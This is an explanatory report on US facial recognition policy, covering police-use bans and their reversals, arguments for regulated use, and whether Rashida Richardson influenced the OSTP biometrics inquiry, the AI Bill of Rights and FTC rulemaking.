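Bans spread quickly and then met resistance. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) reported that Virginia would end its prohibition on local police use that July, a year after approving it. According to a fuller version of the story in Carrier Management (2022), state and local governments passed about two dozen restrictions from 2019 to 2021. Vermont had made an exception for child sex crimes in its nearly complete ban on police use. In New Orleans, where reported homicides had risen 67 per cent in two years, the police superintendent wanted the council to repeal a year-old ban.

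A city can publicly debate a ban for years without knowing what its police are doing. In 2025 The Washington Post revealed that a live facial recognition system had been running in New Orleans for two years without public disclosure. FlowingData's *Undisclosed surveillance with facial recognition in New Orleans* (2025) quotes the Post's description of the system as the first known widespread effort of its kind by police in a major American city.

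San Francisco voted in March 2024 on Proposition E. Biometric Update's *Voters likely pass facial recognition freedoms for police in San Francisco* predicted that the measure would pass and considerably loosen the city's limits on police. That August, a California bill to regulate government use of facial recognition died in committee. *Once Again, California Refused to Endorse Face Surveillance* (Cramer-Mowder and Cagle, 2024) reports that the state had now rejected such a bill three times in five years. Cramer-Mowder and Cagle, both ACLU staff members, were pleased because they thought the bill would have given official approval to a technology they wanted the state to ban.

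The results in 2026 were also mixed. Besides the failure in Minnesota, a Hawaii bill to bar police from using biometric surveillance except under certain conditions is listed as failed in the legislative record for the Hawaii Senate's *SB 2049* (2026). Fresno's city council passed a resolution supporting facial recognition at City Hall, *In Support of Criminal Facial Recognition Technology at City Hall* (2026). A new ordinance in Urbana, Illinois, requires council approval for new police technology and databases, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*. This gives elected officials the veto that the original POST Act bill lacked.

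Congress has not settled the matter. Four Democrats introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act in June 2020. It would have immediately stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition and denied certain federal grants to state and local police forces that did not adopt a similar policy. The bill had no time limit, as Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020) noted, so despite its title it was closer to a ban in practice. The ACLU (2021) endorsed a new version the following June. Supporters introduced the bill again in 2023, and Radio Free's *Now Is the Time for a Federal Ban on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2023) named Rashida Tlaib among the sponsors. That version lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025.

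### The case for regulated use

Opponents of bans point to what police and other agencies would lose. An industry article in SDM, a security trade magazine, argues against bans, citing investigations of child sex offenders and human traffickers. It also reports that Honolulu feared losing access to federal and other states' databases, and that a Colorado House committee voted 12–0 against a ban on public-sector use after officials said it would hamper fraud checks in state programmes. The industry has a commercial interest in opposing bans, but others also see value in police use. *Facing the Future of Surveillance* (2019), published by the watchdog group POGO, accepted that facial recognition could be a "vital law enforcement tool", but warned that it could let the government identify everyone at a gathering.

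A ban could exempt the fraud example, because checking a benefit claimant's identity is verification, and still stop police from using facial recognition to identify strangers. The child abuse cases are a stronger objection because they depend on identification. They also help explain why bans are politically fragile. A law that allows searches for serious crimes under strict conditions may survive a rise in the murder rate better than a complete ban. If it lasts, it could protect more people than a ban that legislators repeal after a year.

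Utah's legislation, as Richardson described it in 2021, shows what such conditions might look like. Only the state's Department of Public Safety may use facial recognition. Before a search, officers must name the specific crime and write a factual account connecting the suspect to it. Staff need training in comparing faces and in implicit bias. An earlier proposal would have required federal immigration agencies to get a warrant to use the state's driver's licence database, but legislators changed it to bar facial recognition for civil immigration enforcement.

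The department must also report each year which types of crime it investigated with the technology and how many likely matches it provided for each. These figures would show whether police were using a tool meant for serious crimes on minor ones, but not how often it was wrong. If the department reported 300 likely matches in robbery cases, a reader could not tell whether 290 or 150 of them were correct.

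Critics of this approach worry that rules make a dangerous technology respectable. In congressional testimony published by the House Oversight Committee Democrats, Meredith Whittaker of AI Now warned that technical standards could hide harm instead of reducing it if they were the only check. New York's experience partly supports the critics, since the NYPD had detailed rules and a search by the fire department still got around them. But San Francisco's ban had gaps too, so workarounds are a reason to write either kind of law carefully, not evidence that one kind is better.

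Richardson's brief is most useful for this drafting work. A legislator could check a bill against its list of gaps to see whether the bill covers other agencies, private cameras and information that nobody requested. The brief appeared about two years after San Francisco's ban and contains no figures to show whether bans reduce wrongful arrests or leave more crimes unsolved. Finding out would require comparing arrests, solved cases and the number of facial recognition searches police ran in cities with and without bans. The search counts would be the hardest to trust, because police had not disclosed the searches at issue in New Orleans and in the Williams case.

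## Did Richardson's views shape federal inquiries into biometrics?

In February 2021, five months before she joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), Richardson co-wrote an op-ed urging President Biden to take the lead on technology and privacy. OSTP opened an inquiry into biometrics while she worked there, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began considering privacy rules while she advised its chair. She was well placed to influence both, but the public evidence does not show which parts, if any, were her work.

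Richardson wrote the op-ed, The Hill's *States are failing on big tech and privacy*, with Albert Fox Cahn, founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York civil rights and privacy group. They argued that states and cities were passing technology laws that companies, and sometimes governments themselves, ignored. New York State, for example, passed a law in 2019 to create a commission on artificial intelligence but never set it up. Richardson and Cahn did not think Biden could fix this by executive order, but they wanted the White House to give state and local officials a "roadmap" for stronger laws and to pressure those who let their commitments lapse. They mentioned facial recognition only once, as a subject of congressional hearings. The op-ed therefore shows that Richardson wanted federal leadership on technology, but not that she wanted any particular rule on biometrics.

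### The White House inquiry

On 8 October 2021, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Public and Private Sector Uses*, which asked the public for evidence and created no rules. OSTP observed that debate and legislation had largely focused on using facial recognition to identify people, in policing and elsewhere. It also wanted to hear about face scans that control access to housing, schools, workplaces and public benefits. Other examples included software that screens job applicants for trustworthiness, classroom tools that judge whether pupils are paying attention, and systems that claim to detect people's intentions in public places.

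The RFI covered both recognition and inference. Recognition included face verification and face identification, as when a camera checks a tenant's face at the door. Inference meant estimating someone's mental or emotional state, such as stress or fear, from their body or behaviour. Interview software that scores an applicant's nervousness is one example. Inference is harder to test because a face match is either right or wrong, but there may be no reliable way to check how nervous an applicant really was.

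OSTP asked about six topics: how organisations used biometrics, how they tested whether the systems worked, security, harms, benefits and governance. The question about harms covered bad science and unequal error rates, but also surveillance, selective profiling and uses the systems' designers had not intended. Under governance, OSTP asked about consent, data retention, audits, evidence in court and how people could challenge decisions.

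Nextgov's *White House Wants to Know How Biometrics Like Facial Recognition Are Being Used* (2021) reported that officials wanted to reduce harm rather than ban the technology. This approach was more cautious than the moratorium Richardson and her co-authors had called for in the 2019 AI Now report. But the RFI set out her employer's position, so it does not show that she had changed her mind.

OSTP received 130 written responses, including 47 from industry, 38 from non-profit groups and 26 from academia. Clearview AI, the International Association of Chiefs of Police and Richardson's former employer, the NYCLU, all took part. OSTP also held two online listening sessions in November 2021. Olszewski, Van Pay and colleagues (2022), in *Synopsis of Responses to OSTP’s Request for Information*, counted 225 participants, of whom 53 spoke. Industry sent the most people, 71, but only ten of them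 spoke, compared with 28 speakers from advocacy groups. (The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy later put attendance at "upwards of 300", perhaps because it counted people who came to both sessions twice.)

Olszewski and colleagues, who prepared the synopsis for OSTP at an outside research institute, found broad support for principles such as avoiding discrimination, but no agreement on bans. Some respondents wanted to ban all police use of biometrics, facial recognition in schools, or software that reads emotions. Others thought bans would stifle innovation and hinder sensible regulation. Many recommended that police get a warrant for face searches and run these searches only to investigate violent felonies.

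Respondents also drew opposite conclusions from the same NIST reports. Some cited the best algorithms, which had accuracy as high as 99.97 per cent and negligible differences between demographic groups, while others cited the weakest, which did much worse on Black, Asian and Native American faces. Both sides could be right because they were describing different products. Olszewski and colleagues did not check any of the claims or try to settle such disputes, so their synopsis records respondents' opinions but does not assess the technology.

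Respondents disagreed even about what the inquiry covered. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *When is a Biometric No Longer a Biometric?*, they differed over whether biometric laws should apply to tools that detect physical conditions such as skin cancer.

### What reached the AI Bill of Rights

In October 2022 OSTP released the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 73-page guide to protecting people from harmful automated systems. Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, lists its five principles:

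- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- People should have protection from abusive data practices and "unchecked use of surveillance technologies".
- People should know when a system is in use and understand how it makes decisions that affect them.
- People should be able to opt out and, where appropriate, deal with a human instead.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised OSTP, told Hendrix that the RFI had helped shape the Blueprint, along with public panels, private meetings and discussions with federal agencies. The Blueprint's five principles include measures similar to several requests from the biometrics inquiry, including proper testing, notice and human oversight, but nothing similar to the proposed bans and moratoria.

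The Blueprint had no legal force, so a landlord or police department could ignore it without penalty. HR Policy Association's *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) quotes the Blueprint's disclaimer that it "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy".

The Blueprint looks much like the roadmap Richardson and Cahn had asked for. But OSTP is an advisory office with no power to regulate companies or police, so it might well have produced a guide even if no one there had read the op-ed. Richardson and Cahn had also criticized the New York law creating the AI commission because it provided no way to make the state comply, and the Blueprint had the same weakness.

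### Evidence of influence at the White House

Richardson joined OSTP three months before it issued the RFI and was there while the office prepared it. She left in February 2022, soon after the comment deadline and before the synopsis and the Blueprint appeared. In her CV, she reports working on policy proposals about AI, privacy and surveillance, and planning and co-leading some of the office's consultations with outside groups. She does not name the RFI, the listening sessions or the Blueprint.

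The RFI overlaps heavily with her 2021 brief, which also covered schools, housing and software that tries to read emotions. But other people shared these concerns, including her co-authors on the 2019 report. It would be stronger evidence of her influence if OSTP had adopted an idea closely associated with her, most obviously her and Kak's concept of suspect development systems, such as gang databases. OSTP did not use the term in the RFI or ask how people end up on police watch lists, although its question about selective profiling came close.

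One response to the RFI cites Richardson and Kak's article on these systems. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice and Institute for Law, Innovation and Technology (2022), at New York University and Temple University, asked for an immediate moratorium on mandatory biometrics in areas such as health, education and welfare. Olszewski and colleagues list a nearly identical proposal in their synopsis. The response's opening footnotes cite the article for points about the worldwide spread of biometrics and the lack of exchange between the Global South and the Global North, not in support of the moratorium. The citation shows that some respondents had read Richardson's work, but not that OSTP acted on it.

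Official credit goes to people other than Richardson. The RFI lists Venkatasubramanian as its contact. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) announced the finished document in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and Center for American Progress' *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI* credits Nelson with leading the drafting. Venkatasubramanian spoke of "a whole team of us", which could include Richardson, but he did not name its members.

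OSTP's account of its six public panels does not list Richardson as a moderator or panelist. Venkatasubramanian, who certainly worked on the project, is not listed either, so her absence is only weak evidence that she was not involved. *OSTP Announces Public Events in November to Engage the American Public* lists co-hosts including the German Marshall Fund, where Richardson had been a fellow, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), on whose advisory board she sat. She may have helped to bring them in, but both were prominent enough in technology policy that OSTP could have approached them anyway.

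Her influence on the inquiry is plausible but unproven. Drafts with her edits, or a colleague's account of who proposed what, would be much better evidence than shared themes.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, so its work on biometrics mostly concerns companies, not police. In its August 2022 notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security*, the agency asked whether it should write new rules on how companies collect, use and sell people's data. Richardson's connection to this notice is easier to document, because her CV says that she helped develop the priority projects of the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, including rulemaking.

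In September 2022 she moderated a panel of consumer advocates at a public forum on the notice. The transcript, the Federal Trade Commission's *Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rulemaking* (2022), shows her asking which groups commercial surveillance harms most and whether collecting less data would reduce discrimination. She also asked how safeguards that depend on parental consent would work for children in foster care or detention. Facial recognition came up when Katrina Fitzgerald of EPIC said the software used to monitor online exams was worse at recognising Black faces, and worse still at recognising Black women's. Richardson thanked her and called on the next speaker.

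Her questions were consistent with her earlier writing about who suffers from surveillance, but as a moderator who worked for the agency, she would also have asked what it wanted to know. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Participates in FTC Event on “Commercial Surveillance and Data Security” Proposed Rulemaking* took her questions as a sign of the commission's focus on civil rights and young people's privacy. Richardson spoke about the proposed rules again that October, at an advertising industry conference. In AdExchanger's *How The FTC Is Prioritizing Privacy*, her examples of sensitive data are location and health records, and biometrics do not come up.

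The FTC's policy statement of 18 May 2023 was directly about biometrics, but it appeared the month after Richardson left. The commission warned companies about threats to privacy, data security and fairness, and gave examples of practices it might treat as illegal, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5*. Richardson's CV lists drafting and editing policy statements among her duties, and the FTC could well have started on this one before she left, but the CV does not show whether she worked on it.

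Her connection to the Rite Aid case is weaker. In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The commission alleged that Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Richardson had left the FTC eight months earlier. She lists finding leads for investigations among her duties there, but does not name Rite Aid or any other company.

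### What remains in 2026

Little of this work still constrains anyone. The RFI closed in January 2022, and the Blueprint is now on an archived Biden White House website labeled as historical material.

The FTC had not finished its commercial surveillance rule when Donald Trump chose Andrew Ferguson to lead the agency. Ferguson wanted Congress to set privacy rules, and The Record's *Trump FTC pick seen as mixed bag for data privacy enforcement* reported that privacy advocates feared the rule would be abandoned. Ferguson's head of consumer protection, Christopher Mufarrige, later dismissed terms such as "surveillance advertising" as name-calling, according to AdExchanger's *The FTC’s New Consumer Protection Chief Plans To Be Objective About Targeted Advertising*. It is unclear whether the commission has formally withdrawn the 2022 notice.

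The FTC's website still lists Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya's *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act*, although all three have left the commission. However, Steptoe's *FTC Policy Statement on Use of Biometric Information Technology Lays the Groundwork* explains that such statements do not have the force of law. They describe how the commission interprets the existing ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and new commissioners may interpret it differently. The Rite Aid settlement was binding, but the chain closed its last stores in October 2025.

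### Richardson's own statements since July 2021

No known statement by Richardson alone about facial recognition or biometrics dates from after she joined OSTP. Her 2023 CV lists talks, interviews and articles up to the middle of that year, and no title after July 2021 mentions either subject. A May 2022 panel on "complex surveillance" may have touched on them.

Two works Richardson co-wrote come closest. The 2022 article with Kak discusses India's biometric identity system. A December 2021 report, which she wrote with Mizue Aizeki for the Immigrant Defense Project, covers digital identity projects in cities. In its subtitle, they accuse such projects of "reinforcing inequality and increasing surveillance". Richardson's jobs may partly explain why there is so little else, since federal advisers and company lawyers are usually less free than researchers to criticise policy in public.
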